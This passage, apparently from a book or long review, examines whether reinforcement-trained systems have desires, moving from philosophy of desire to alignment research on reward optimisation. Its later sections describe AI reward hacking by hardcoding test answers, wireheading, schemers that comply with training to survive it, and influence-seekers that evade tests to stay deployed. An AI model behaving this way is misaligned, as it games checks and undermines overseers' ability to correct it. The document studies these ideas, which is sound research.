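Copying makes it harder to maintain that a system's training determines whether it is an agent. Engineers can load one trained network into a thousand robots, 999 of which have never learned anything. If the copies are agents because their behaviour goes back to the right kind of training, then a system that learned by imitating a trained agent seems to be an agent for the same reason. Butlin can't easily reply that the copies are the original program running in new places, because he says that his claims concern particular running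 systems and not algorithms. Most people would probably want to treat all thousand robots alike, which suggests that we care more about what is in them now than about which of them was trained.

The alternative is to define action by what happens at the moment of choice. Butlin objects that neither AlexNet nor DQN, the Atari player, does much reasoning before it produces an output, so this definition has trouble explaining why only DQN is an agent. One could reply that perhaps neither is. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that an agent must be able to model what would result from its actions, which a learner with only stored values cannot do. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) allows for degrees of agency. On this account, reinforcement learners in general satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and those that search ahead with a model can do something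 that we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

The higher of these two grades is closer to preference because a system that searches ahead can pass the devaluation test. The lower grade also includes habits, and Butlin says his account of goals is not meant to distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour.

### Desire as what drives learning

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory equates desire with a disposition to act. The man has that disposition, yet it would be odd to say that he wants the radios on. A robot that follows a fixed table of movements is much like him.

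Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire develops Dretske's idea that desires determine what will drive an animal's learning. Schroeder starts with the familiar effects of desire, such as action, pleasure and a shift of attention, and looks for their common cause in the brain. He finds it in the reward system that releases dopamine. He argues that this system uses representations of things to produce a signal that drives learning. On his theory, to desire something is to represent it in a way that drives this kind of learning, and a desire could exist without the feelings and actions it usually causes.

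*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells an example from Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly. Juan is learning to dance. He steps back at the right moment, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a signal that strengthens the step, he desired the smile, or more likely the approval it expressed.

On this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this will seem outlandish, because nobody learns what desire is by hearing about reward-based learning. Schroeder can reply that people also learn what water is without hearing about hydrogen, yet chemistry told us what water is. But if the reward system turned out not to be the common cause of action and the other phenomena associated with desire, he would have identified the wrong thing. Tan accepts the theory and applies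 it to machines in an undergraduate thesis, *Can Machines Have Desires?* (2019). On Tan's view, a learner with an actor that chooses and a critic that evaluates could have desires, provided that it can represent the things it desires.

In a machine, however, the reward often comes from outside the policy. A separate program checks whether the rubbish robot has picked up a can and sends +1 to the learning algorithm. The robot's policy may represent cans too, but that representation does not produce the reward. So the robot might desire to collect cans if we count the checking program as part of it, but not if we count only the policy. When we talk about what an animal wants, we do include its reward system, even though other parts of its brain move its muscles. But those parts develop together and stay together for life, while an engineer can connect a robot to a new reward program in an afternoon.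 Nexi is a harder case, because the representation that led to its rewards was in the trainer's head, and if we count that as part of the system, the desire we find is the trainer's.

The theory also has to account for systems that no longer learn. People keep their desires while asleep, so Schroeder does not require the signal to be always active. He says that to desire something is to be organised so that representing it would help produce the signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb wired to a switch. The robot arms that practised inserting memory modules got their reward from a small network that recognised success in camera images. With that network attached and able to send its signal, an arm could qualify as having a desire even while its policy was not changing. If the engineers deleted the network before shipping the arm, the theory implies that the arm would lose its desire,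 although it would move exactly as before.

Schroeder could accept this and say that the shipped arm has only habits, like the man with the radios. That seems right for a plain policy but wrong for a planner that still predicts where each route leads, rates the results and changes its route when it finds out that a result is bad. If we deny that this planner wants anything because its ratings no longer train it, we treat learning from reward, which usually accompanies wanting, as all there is to wanting.

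Pober's revision would help here, as it ties desire to the reward that the reward system expects. The system also computes the reward it has received, and Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to that. Pober describes Marge, who finds the thought of frog legs revolting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have desired frog legs all along, since her reward system was already set to treat them as a reward. On Pober's version, she begins to desire them once she has learned to expect reward from them.

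This makes a large difference for machines, because learned values estimate expected reward. A frozen DQN still uses its learned values to choose each move, although it will never receive another reward, so under the revised theory it could keep its desires after training. But a desire has to be for something, so DQN would need to represent the source of the expected reward as well as its amount.

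### Computers that "don't give a damn"

John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) thinks he was basically right, and that reinforcement learning shows what classical computers lacked. She argues that a mind represents how things are and also continually rates them as better or worse relative to its goals. It uses these ratings to select what to look at, remember and do.

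Some of her evidence comes from cases where one would not expect rewards to matter. When experimenters show a different picture to each eye, people see the two pictures alternately. A picture paired with a reward tends to appear first or last longer, and a picture paired with punishment tends to be seen less. People are also better at remembering to do something later if they will be paid for it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system, are generally worse at this kind of remembering, though not every study has found this.

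Chandra Sripada defended a related view of people in a 2025 paper, *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture*. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he listed reinforcement learning models of economic choice, attention, self-control and deliberation. He thinks it plausible that people are reinforcement learners throughout, but considers this an open empirical question.

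Haas does not claim that evaluation guides every selection the mind makes, because a single counterexample would refute that. She also does not claim that evaluation is prior to thinking and perceiving, which would be hard to test because one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some reward.

Haas's evidence supports the view that minds evaluate, but it doesn't show that everything that evaluates has a mind or cares about anything. Chess programs in Haugeland's day already rated positions and chose the move that led to the best one, but they did not impress him. Reinforcement learning adds ratings that change with the system's own experience, which is a real difference. If caring is just assessing how things are going in relation to a goal, as Haas suggests, then a Q-learner cares a little. Many people will feel that this misses Haugeland's point, because nothing seems good or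 bad *for* the Q-learner. They usually mean either that it feels nothing or that it has nothing to lose.

### Does wanting require feeling?

Galen Strawson argued that there can be no desire without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He imagined creatures that could feel pleasure and displeasure but had no disposition to act. These creatures would still seem to want the things that would please them, so desire cannot depend on a disposition to act.

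His opponents reply that pleasure is usually a result of getting what one wants, and a result is not the same thing as its cause. The rats that lost their dopamine starved beside food they still liked, which also suggests that liking and wanting are separate. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* claims that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut sends reward signals about sugar and fat to the brain. If so, a theory that tied desire to pleasure would not rule out desires in machines that feel nothing. But anyone who defines pleasure as a feeling will say that the gut's reward signals are not pleasure.

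At the other extreme, *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) implies that any trained system meets Strawson's requirement, because learning requires feeling. Berg draws on evidence that evaluation and feeling are inseparable in the brain, and concludes that the training of current AI systems already produces experience on a large scale. But a program could evaluate without feeling, even if a brain can't. Berg's claim also covers systems trained by gradient methods in general, which would include AlexNet, so feeling would not help to distinguish systems that want something from those that only classify images.

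At the 2026 symposium, Butlin asked in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* which states in a machine could be pleasant or unpleasant if the machine were conscious. He proposed that such a state must pick out something present or imagined, such as an action or a scene, and motivate a response that amounts to an evaluation of it. Withdrawing from a rearing cobra is such a response, and so is stopping when one touches a bruise. Turning left at a junction out of habit is not, because it is not an evaluation of the junction.

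Many trained networks fail this test because the reward arrives only after the network has produced its output, so nothing in the network evaluates the input in light of it. Some transformers do better because they receive past rewards as part of their input and can relate them to their earlier actions. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, also does better. It has a network that rates possible future positions, and those ratings affect its choice of move even during ordinary play, when it receives no reward and does not learn. Butlin thinks that DQN's action values are more like an urge than a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, because they are the last step of the evaluation and do not feed into any further thought.

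Butlin concludes that many states in current systems are candidates for preferences or desires, and he finds no reason to require continued training. He also mentions evaluative representations in language models, which seem to come more from how a model portrays a character than from reinforcement learning.

Suppose that some of these systems do feel. We might then expect high reward to feel good and low reward to feel bad. Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, spells out what this expectation assumes. The prediction error in a program would have to play the same role as dopamine in a brain, the program would have to be conscious at all, and similar roles would have to produce similar feelings. Even with all this granted, there is a mathematical problem. Let an engineer add a constant c to every reward and rewrite the algorithm so that it subtracts c again whenever it uses the reward:

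δ = (R + c) − c + γV(s′) − V(s)

The prediction error δ stays the same, as does everything the system learns and does. But if we measure the system's happiness by its reward, it is now much happier. In Thomas's 2026 talk *Qualia Optimization*, the same game-playing system scores 7 under one description and 700 under another. Changing how we read the computer's memory has a similar effect. The eight bits 10100100 stand for 164 under one convention, −36 under another and 37 if we read them backwards.

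Relabelling the rewards can change prediction errors too, so Thomas tries a third measure, how much more likely an action becomes. In the earlier example, a rewarded press raised the probability of pressing from 0.5 to about 0.73, a ratio of about 1.46 that relabelling cannot change. But it is unclear how to define reinforcement for systems in general, and on this measure a system that had finished learning would feel nothing. Thomas ends without a measure that satisfies him. Parr (2026), in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, offers some evidence against this third measure in people. During classical conditioning, their feelings seemed to follow how good a stimulus was compared with some reference point, not how much it reinforced.

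Thomas's problem is much less serious for preferences than for feelings, because a preference needs only a ranking, and perhaps the size of the gaps between options. Pleasure and pain also need a point where good turns into bad, which reward numbers do not provide. So reward might settle what a system prefers without settling how it feels, or whether it feels anything.

### Does wanting require a body at stake?

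Some people hold that only living things have interests, because they have to keep themselves going, and that nothing can be good or bad for something that isn't alive. A rat that finds no food dies, but when the rubbish robot's battery goes flat, it loses 50 points and waits for someone to plug it in.

Butlin discusses this objection to machine feeling. He answers that animals have pleasant and unpleasant experiences about things outside themselves, such as reproduction, which does not keep the animal alive. A non-living system could have the same internal processes that underlie those experiences, and if experience depends only on what happens inside a system, it would have the experiences too. Someone who thinks feeling requires a living body will reject the last step, since on that view keeping oneself alive is part of what makes the internal processes matter. The animal example is not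 decisive either, because an animal that cares about reproduction is still a living thing with a body to maintain.

The requirement of having something to lose looks weaker for preferences. A woman who writes her will may care very much which of her nephews gets the house, though she will be dead when it happens and neither choice affects her body. Perhaps she could form this preference only because she is a living creature with a history of needs. But that would explain how people come to have preferences, without showing that a preference consists in having something to lose.

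The body has a more modest role in Spurrett's point about limbs. A creature with one set of limbs and several uses for them has to set priorities, so having a body helps explain why preferences are useful. Whether or not it can die, a robot with one gripper and two toys to sort has the same problem.

### Whose preferences are they?

If a trained robot does have preferences, its trainer put them there, which may seem to make them the trainer's and not the robot's. In a 2026 talk, Sripada gives the most developed argument for this kind of conclusion, but he applies it to responsibility, by which he means that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate.

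1. Someone or something other than the agent sets its reward function, a designer in the case of a robot and biology in the case of an animal.
2. An agent that knows what its actions lead to, and makes no mistakes, can choose only what its reward function favours.
3. The agent cannot learn a different reward function, because the reward function is the standard by which learning counts as an improvement.
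4. So an agent with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently do good, and cannot learn to.
5. An agent in that position is not responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada's example is an agent that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might take the grapes by accident or because it does not know which path leads where, but it cannot take them with full knowledge and without error. Unlike most older arguments against responsibility, this one does not assume either that the laws of nature determine everything we do or that we are responsible for an action only if we are also responsible for the desire behind it.

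Making the agent's world larger does not help, and having the agent sometimes act at random only makes it harder to predict. An engineer could add a higher-order reward function that selects among ordinary ones, but the higher one would still be fixed. She could tell the agent to do whatever morality requires, but she could equally have told it to do whatever its selfish interests require, and then no moral reasoning would persuade it to do otherwise.

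A subtler reply compares the agent to someone who learns from evidence. Two people who start with very different beliefs will come to agree if they see enough evidence, as long as neither begins completely certain. Perhaps an agent with enough experience could likewise arrive at the right aims. Sripada answers that this compares the wrong things. A person's beliefs correspond to the agent's learned values, which do change. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard for beliefs, which evidence does not change. Treating reward as evidence about some further value does not solve the problem, because that value would then be the fixed standard.

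Sripada allows that people come to care about new things. He suggests that biology fixes a basis for attachment in people. A boy who watches the Detroit Lions with his father and friends becomes attached to the team through the company and the displays of athleticism, and the team itself then becomes a source of reward. This would explain why a football fan does not switch to a more exciting team. It also makes the first premise less restrictive for people than the cheese example suggests, because people can come to care about things, such as the Lions, that are not biologically fixed.

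The step to the conclusion is doubtful. A woman might be so honest that she could not knowingly cheat a customer. By Sripada's reasoning she deserves no credit, because someone with her aims could not competently do otherwise. Yet we usually admire such people more than those who struggle to be honest. Sripada could say that we are mistaken, and his argument gives him some reason to. But if the argument rules out praise as well as blame, its premises need to be more certain than our confidence that she deserves some praise.

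Owning a desire also differs from being responsible for it. A woman may love her brother without having decided to, and without deserving credit for it, and her love is still her own. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes has a better claim that his craving is foreign to him. Neither chose the desire, but the woman would keep hers if she could decide. By this test, an instilled preference becomes the agent's own if the agent can examine it in light of everything else it cares about and still stand by it.

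Upbringing shows that people can have real preferences that others instilled in them. Parents reward children for sharing, practising the piano and telling the truth, hoping to produce lasting preferences. But parents do not write the child's reward function. Their praise works only because the child already cares about approval, and it competes with friends, boredom and whatever else the child enjoys. The child can also argue with her parents, and she goes on learning after she leaves home. As an adult she may love the piano and still think her parents were wrong about religion.

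A robot's designer has far more control over what counts as reward and when learning stops. More importantly, the rubbish robot cannot review its ranking of heaps above single cans, because it has no other concerns that could make that ranking look petty or mistaken. Its preference is not foreign to it in the way the smoker's craving is, because it conflicts with nothing else in the robot. But the robot cannot endorse the preference either. The preference is the robot's own only in the sense that it is in the robot and drives its behaviour. A machine that could weigh one concern against another, revise its ranking and act on the result would have a better claim to preferences of its own, even if all its concerns came from a trainer.

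Sripada also assumes that an agent aims at whatever its reward function favours. The honest woman's parents may have rewarded her for answers that sounded honest, yet she came to care about honesty itself. In the same way, an agent rewarded for cheese might come to pursue yellow things, or the smell of the kitchen. It could then knowingly and competently leave the cheese where it was.

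## Does reward training make a system want reward, or something else?

Sripada's cheese agent can knowingly choose only what its reward function favours. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning similarly, as training an agent to maximise reward. Some alignment researchers, who study how to give AI systems the goals that people intend, concluded that a capable enough system would try to seize control of its own reward. Alex Turner held the textbook view throughout his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, then decided it was a mistake.

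### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that ordinary training probably won't produce a system that cares mainly about reward, because of what reward does in the algorithm.

Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts a piece of rubbish in a bin. Each press sends +1 to a policy-gradient algorithm, which changes the robot's network after the action but never gives the network the number as an input. While the robot is tidying, the activity in its network mostly concerns rubbish and bins, so the press strengthens dispositions such as reaching for a can that is in view. The network need not represent the button at all. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes,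 but this gives it a reason to press the button only if something in the robot already favours doing so.

Turner thinks the word "reward" is misleading because it sounds natural that a robot would want its reward. He suggests reading "cognition-updater" instead, since it sounds much less natural that a robot would want an update to its cognition. He accepts that a system can come to want reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought. But it also strengthens other thoughts active at the time, such as those about friends and the way to the pizza shop.

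A robot might think about reward early in training, and training might then strengthen that thought. Turner responds by asking why a robot trained in a blue room wouldn't likewise come to put rubbish away in order to see a blue wall. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the wall is blue whether or not the robot succeeds, so thinking about it doesn't help the robot choose what to do. Reward comes only with success, so predicting it would help the robot choose its actions.

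Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He later withdrew this as a general claim, because the policy gradient can also change numbers in the network that played no part in producing the rewarded action. He still expects training to build on what is already there. For example, someone who already runs from wolves can easily learn to run from bears.

In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. He expects to reach similar conclusions about many model-based systems, but allows for exceptions such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition.

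His second claim is that a reward function does not express how good outcomes are. Designers often reward a robot for each step towards a door, even though nobody cares about the steps themselves. This is compatible with the theorems about which preferences a reward can express. They show that a designer could write her preferences as a reward, but they don't imply that every reward in use expresses somebody's preferences.

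Some of the disagreement is about words. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, recommends separating the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. The textbooks are right that the algorithm searches for policies with high reward, but Turner's claim is about what those policies aim at.

### Does reward hacking refute him?

Language models sometimes cheat on programming tasks by writing out the correct test answers instead of a program that works them out. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some readers took it as evidence against Turner. He replied that the term covers two different things. A model that writes out the answers has found an unintended way to pass the tests, whereas a reward optimiser would try to increase the reward number directly, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it.

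This reply seems right, since a model could cheat because it has learned to make tests pass, without caring about the reward it then receives. But it also makes the dispute harder to settle. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what people have written about AI. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake, and Turner argued only against the last of these possibilities.

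### Wouldn't training favour a robot that wanted reward?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human comparisons, objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than a policy of completing the task, so training should select the reward-seeking policy over time.

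A robot that wants reward can earn more than one that wants the task done if the trainer makes mistakes. Suppose that five of 100 pieces of rubbish are too awkward for the robot to pick up, but the trainer will press the reward button if the robot pushes them out of sight under a cabinet. A robot that wants the rubbish in the bin earns 95 rewards, while one that wants the button pressed earns 100. If the trainer made no mistakes, both would earn the same, and training would not favour either.

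One of Turner's two replies is that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a creature that wants it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible. Christiano considers this weak evidence, because much besides reward shapes what people want. The two cases also differ because our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a goal, whereas a language model has read about reward before anyone starts to reward it.

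The other reply is that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the robot earns a point only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours going to red things just as strongly. This is correct, but Christiano points out that the argument requires the reward to match the task perfectly, which it seldom does.

Even an imperfect match may not change what a robot wants. Proofs that an algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner remarks that a learning algorithm could then make anyone a drug addict, however far away the drugs were. A real robot can't safely try everything, because it would soon fall down the stairs. If our robot never pushes anything under the cabinet, no press can strengthen that habit.

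A robot that understands its training might also avoid the cabinet deliberately, if it wants rubbish in bins and can foresee that being rewarded for hiding rubbish would make it hide more. People refuse a first cigarette for similar reasons. However, Daniel Filan pointed out that training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things, which would push a system towards discovering how to fool its trainer. So the outcome depends on how often the robot has the chance to exploit the trainer's mistakes, and on whether it understands how they would change it before it has learned to exploit them.

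### When the network can see its reward

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a model-free algorithm can produce a network that pursues reward. He compares two networks that choose between a left and a right lever. The first has no input. If the left lever gives reward during training, this network learns to choose left. It keeps choosing left indefinitely, even after engineers switch learning off and move the reward to the right lever.

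The second network receives a record of its recent choices and rewards, and the good and bad levers sometimes swap during training. It learns to change levers after a run of failures, and it still does this after engineers switch learning off. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 99. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap, so four failures in a row raise the odds to 256 to 99, and changing levers makes sense. A network can learn to act as if it did this calculation, although the algorithm that trained it has no model of levers or swaps.

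This is a good counterexample to any claim that model-free training can produce only fixed responses. It is less clear that the second network wants reward. Gwern notes that a rule that needs little computation could replace the calculation. A rule to change levers after four failures in a row would produce much the same behavior without any planning. The network also responds to the number in its input, which always matched the true reward in training. If an engineer fed it a 1 after every choice, nothing in its input would prompt it to change levers, even if neither lever was producing any reward.

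In the comments on Turner's essay, Wei Dai described how such a network might go further. A curious system notices that a number in its input varies with its own behaviour, and it considers trying to raise that number. Even if it decides not to, a slight change that made it try would earn more reward, so training should push it that way. Quintin Pope answered that policy-gradient methods cannot look ahead and strengthen only what the system has tried. Another commenter, Vaniver, thought that one try might be enough to make the system keep pursuing the number. Turner replied that simpler dispositions might already be earning the reward by then, leaving little for training to strengthen.

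### Byrnes's little demon

Turner's restriction to model-free methods leaves out systems that search through options. In one common method, a language model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The system as a whole aims for a high score by design, regardless of what the language model inside it is like.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, argues that a planner need not aim at reward. The planner in Byrnes (2021), *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, is a model-based learner that cannot check a plan against the real reward function in advance. It learns what brings reward only from experience, so it evaluates plans using its own estimates of how good things are.

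He pictures this as an agent with desires and a demon who edits them. By "desire" he means anything in the agent's thinking that leads it to choose one option over another, including a craving for a cigarette. The demon sees the reward. If the agent assigns an event 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. But the demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. Desires therefore attach to concepts that were active when the reward came. Together, the demon and the agent form a system that learns to get reward, but the agent itself wants food, friends or tidy rooms.

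The agent may also have a concept of reward, and training may attach a desire to that concept. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He expects weak drives to be more common, partly because of a principle he calls "finders keepers". Once one desire predicts the reward correctly, no error remains for training to correct, so training attaches no desire to a concept learned later.

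This is Kamin's blocking effect, with the older desire in place of the light. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can show what happens when a trainer makes mistakes. Suppose that when the robot first understands the button, its desire for binned rubbish is already 1, its desire for a button press is 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Event | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Desire for binned rubbish afterwards | Desire for a press afterwards |
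|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish binned, button pressed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Button pressed by mistake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rubbish binned, button pressed | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Button pressed by mistake | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Rubbish binned, button pressed | 1.38 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The robot acquires a desire for the press only because of the mistakes. They make its desire for binned rubbish shrink towards 0 and its desire for a press grow towards 1, because only the press predicts the reward every time. Christiano's prediction is therefore right in this example if training goes on long enough and the mistakes continue. If training stops after the five events in the table, the robot has both desires.

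*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two ways training can go wrong. If the demon edits for too long, the system's desires match the reward function, including its errors, and a system rewarded for human approval may learn to force people to approve. If he stops too early, what the system wants depends heavily on which lessons happened to come first. Byrnes does not claim to have a neat solution.

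His best human example is an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to it, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Their behavior follows the learned estimate, and because they never take the drug, the reward never corrects that estimate. Some people change their own reward, as when someone with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

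In familiar situations, a planner whose estimates predict reward accurately will behave just like one that aims at reward. The two behave differently in new situations, where the estimates rest on old experience, and an inventive planner will often consider plans nobody has tried. Byrnes's account also relies on his view that the brain learns in roughly this way. Christiano doubts that human desires come entirely from such learning, and cites the fear of death as an apparent exception.

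### Three motives, one training record

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a model that covers both sides of this dispute. Their behavioural selection model starts from the consequences of what a system does. It asks which "cognitive patterns", meaning the parts of a system's thinking that drive its choices, act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. They draw these consequences as a causal graph. For our robot, a simple version is a chain:

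rubbish goes in the bin → the trainer sees it → the trainer presses the button → the algorithm receives +1 → the pattern becomes stronger → the pattern controls the robot in use → the robot affects the world for years

A motive can aim at any point on the chain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, January 2026) describes three main families. Kludges are bundles of separate motives that mostly aim at early points and together produce the behaviour that training rewards. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something just before it, such as reward. Schemers aim at something beyond selection, and comply with training to survive it.

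Suppose all the bins in the training room are blue, and the robot has put 1,000 pieces of rubbish in them without a failure. Its engineers then switch learning off permanently, tell the robot they have done so, and put it in a storeroom. The storeroom has crumpled paper on the floor, a grey bin, and a blue basket of clean shirts. The trainer's remote, which still records points, lies on a shelf, and the door to the street is open.

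| Motive | Why the robot binned rubbish in training | What it does in the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| A bundle of proxies: pick up crumpled things, drop them into blue containers | Crumpled things were rubbish, and blue containers were bins | Drops the paper on the shirts |
| Reward | Each piece brought a press | Takes the remote and presses the button |
| To explore the city for years | Engineers would have retrained a robot that left rubbish lying about | Leaves by the open door |

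A robot that simply wanted tidy rooms would use the grey bin, and its training record would match those of the other three robots.

Bayes' rule shows why a longer record wouldn't help. Suppose an engineer gives the proxies a probability of 0.6, the desire for reward 0.3 and the desire to explore 0.1. All three motives would lead to 1,000 successes, so the record is equally likely under each, and her probabilities stay the same. Then, in the storeroom, the robot goes for the remote. If she thinks this has a probability of 0.05 under the first motive, 0.9 under the second and 0.2 under the third, this one observation changes her probabilities to about 0.09, 0.84 and 0.06.

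The learning algorithm has the same difficulty as the engineer, because it receives the same actions and rewards in all three cases. The rewards therefore don't favour one of these motives over another. They can still rule out motives that lead to worse behaviour, such as a wish to stand still.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. It counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents whatever grades its work and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model may act just like one that cares about their intentions. The definition also covers a model that wants reward only as a means to something else. Turner's definition doesn't require a system to represent reward, but it does require the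 system to give up the task for reward. A model could therefore be a reward-seeker by the paper's definition without being a reward optimiser by Turner's.

### What decides between them

If several motives would earn a system equal reward, other influences must determine which one it develops. Redwood Research calls these influences implicit priors. One is simplicity. A goal that applies everywhere, such as reward, may be strengthened by every task, while a liking for blue containers is strengthened only by tasks that involve them. This favours both reward-seekers and schemers over systems with many proxy goals.

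Schemers, however, have an extra step in their reasoning. The exploring robot has to work out that binning rubbish will keep it in use, and that it should stop if it no longer does. The second part never affects what the robot does in training. Mallen suggests that such unused reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a robot that seeks reward without any further purpose. Psychologists would recognise this from misers, who come to want money for itself after first wanting it as a means to other things. But if training changes the parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour very little, the unused reasoning might remain.

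The other influence is what a system has already learned. The robot in the training room can't seek reward until it has some concept of reward, and by then it may already be getting full reward by pursuing proxies. A language model, however, has been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has said that he overlooked this in 2022. He now considers reward optimisers more likely, partly because a model trained on text saying that clever AIs pursue reward may come to see itself as one of them. He still predicts that standard training will not produce reward optimisers unless someone tries to.

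Whether a system becomes a schemer could also depend on the order in which it learns things. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) considers two routes. On one, a system acquires a long-term goal by accident, perhaps before it understands that it is in training. Once it does understand, the goal gives it a reason to perform well so that training doesn't change the goal. Engineers could try to remove such goals beforehand by testing the system in many unusual situations, but they may not test enough of them, or know when the system has begun to understand that it is in training. On the other route, the system first understands that it is in training, and training then changes its goals until they motivate it to perform well.

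Nobody knows how strong these reasons for expecting one motive over another are. The model also leaves out some possible influences. Mallen has written that reflection may be the main source of an AI's motives, and that motives may spread between systems in use, much as culture has shaped human motives since our ancestors evolved. Training may also stop well short of the fittest behaviour. A real system could easily have a mixture of motives, such as a liking for tidy rooms, some interest in reward and a few odd habits about blue containers.

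### Wanting to be selected

Reward is only one of the things a fitness-seeker might want. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, several similar motives are just as plausible, because they are about as simple and fit training about as well.

The familiar kind of reward-seeking system wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. A second kind cares only about the return on its current action, the discounted total of the rewards that follow it. Basic policy-gradient training uses this return to strengthen the action. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models, and there is no discounting, the two kinds behave alike.

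Seeking return can differ from seeking total reward when rewards come at several points. Suppose a robot can earn 3 now and nothing later, or 2 now and 4 on the next step, and training uses a discount factor of 0.1. The return is 3 for the first option and 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 for the second. A system that seeks return takes the first option, although the second brings twice as much total reward.

A third kind wants influence, which means that it wants to be the pattern that controls the system in use. It will give up reward to get this. Mallen illustrates the difference with what he calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside a sealed computer, and let it see that they may not put it into use if it misbehaves. A system that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum. One that seeks influence should decline, because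 accepting would end its chances of being used. (Either might refuse simply because it doesn't believe the offer.)

Developers who remove every system that fails such tests may therefore be selecting for influence-seekers, which are harder to detect. Mallen also thinks influence-seekers could come directly from ordinary training. For example, a schemer that lost track of why it wanted to stay in use would then want only to stay in use.

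All of these motives are tied to training, so it is unclear how they would affect behavior outside it. A reward-seeker in a storeroom with no remote, no trainer and no further learning has no reward to pursue. Redwood Research suggests that it might act as if it were still in training, on the slim chance that it was. During training, this habit would have earned reward whenever the system wrongly believed that nobody was scoring it. Otherwise, weaker motives might take over, and the robot with a slight liking for tidy rooms might start to tidy because it likes them tidy. If the system thought about its situation long enough, it might also drop the desire for reward, since wanting "more reward" gives little guidance once it controls the remote.

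## What do trained systems turn out to pursue, and does it last?

The storeroom robot test was invented, but researchers have run real tests like it. They train a system until it does well, then change something that had always accompanied success, and watch what the system does.

### Boats and coins

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, which came about by accident. A program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which most people take the aim to be finishing quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the engineers assumed that a good racer would score well. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored on average 20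 per cent more than human players.

The program's behaviour followed the score and not the race, which is relevant to the test of whether a system aims at the outcome or the signal. But nobody had rewarded it for finishing, so there was no reason for the race to matter to it. Its behaviour also doesn't show that it wanted points. Because it earned points only by hitting targets, it may have been pursuing either one, or it may just have repeated a sequence of turns that had scored well.

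An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when, unlike in the boat race, the engineers reward the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put coins in random places, the trained agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that behaved correctly in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

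An agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent could have done better because it was better at dodging monsters and lava, rather than because it had any interest in coins.

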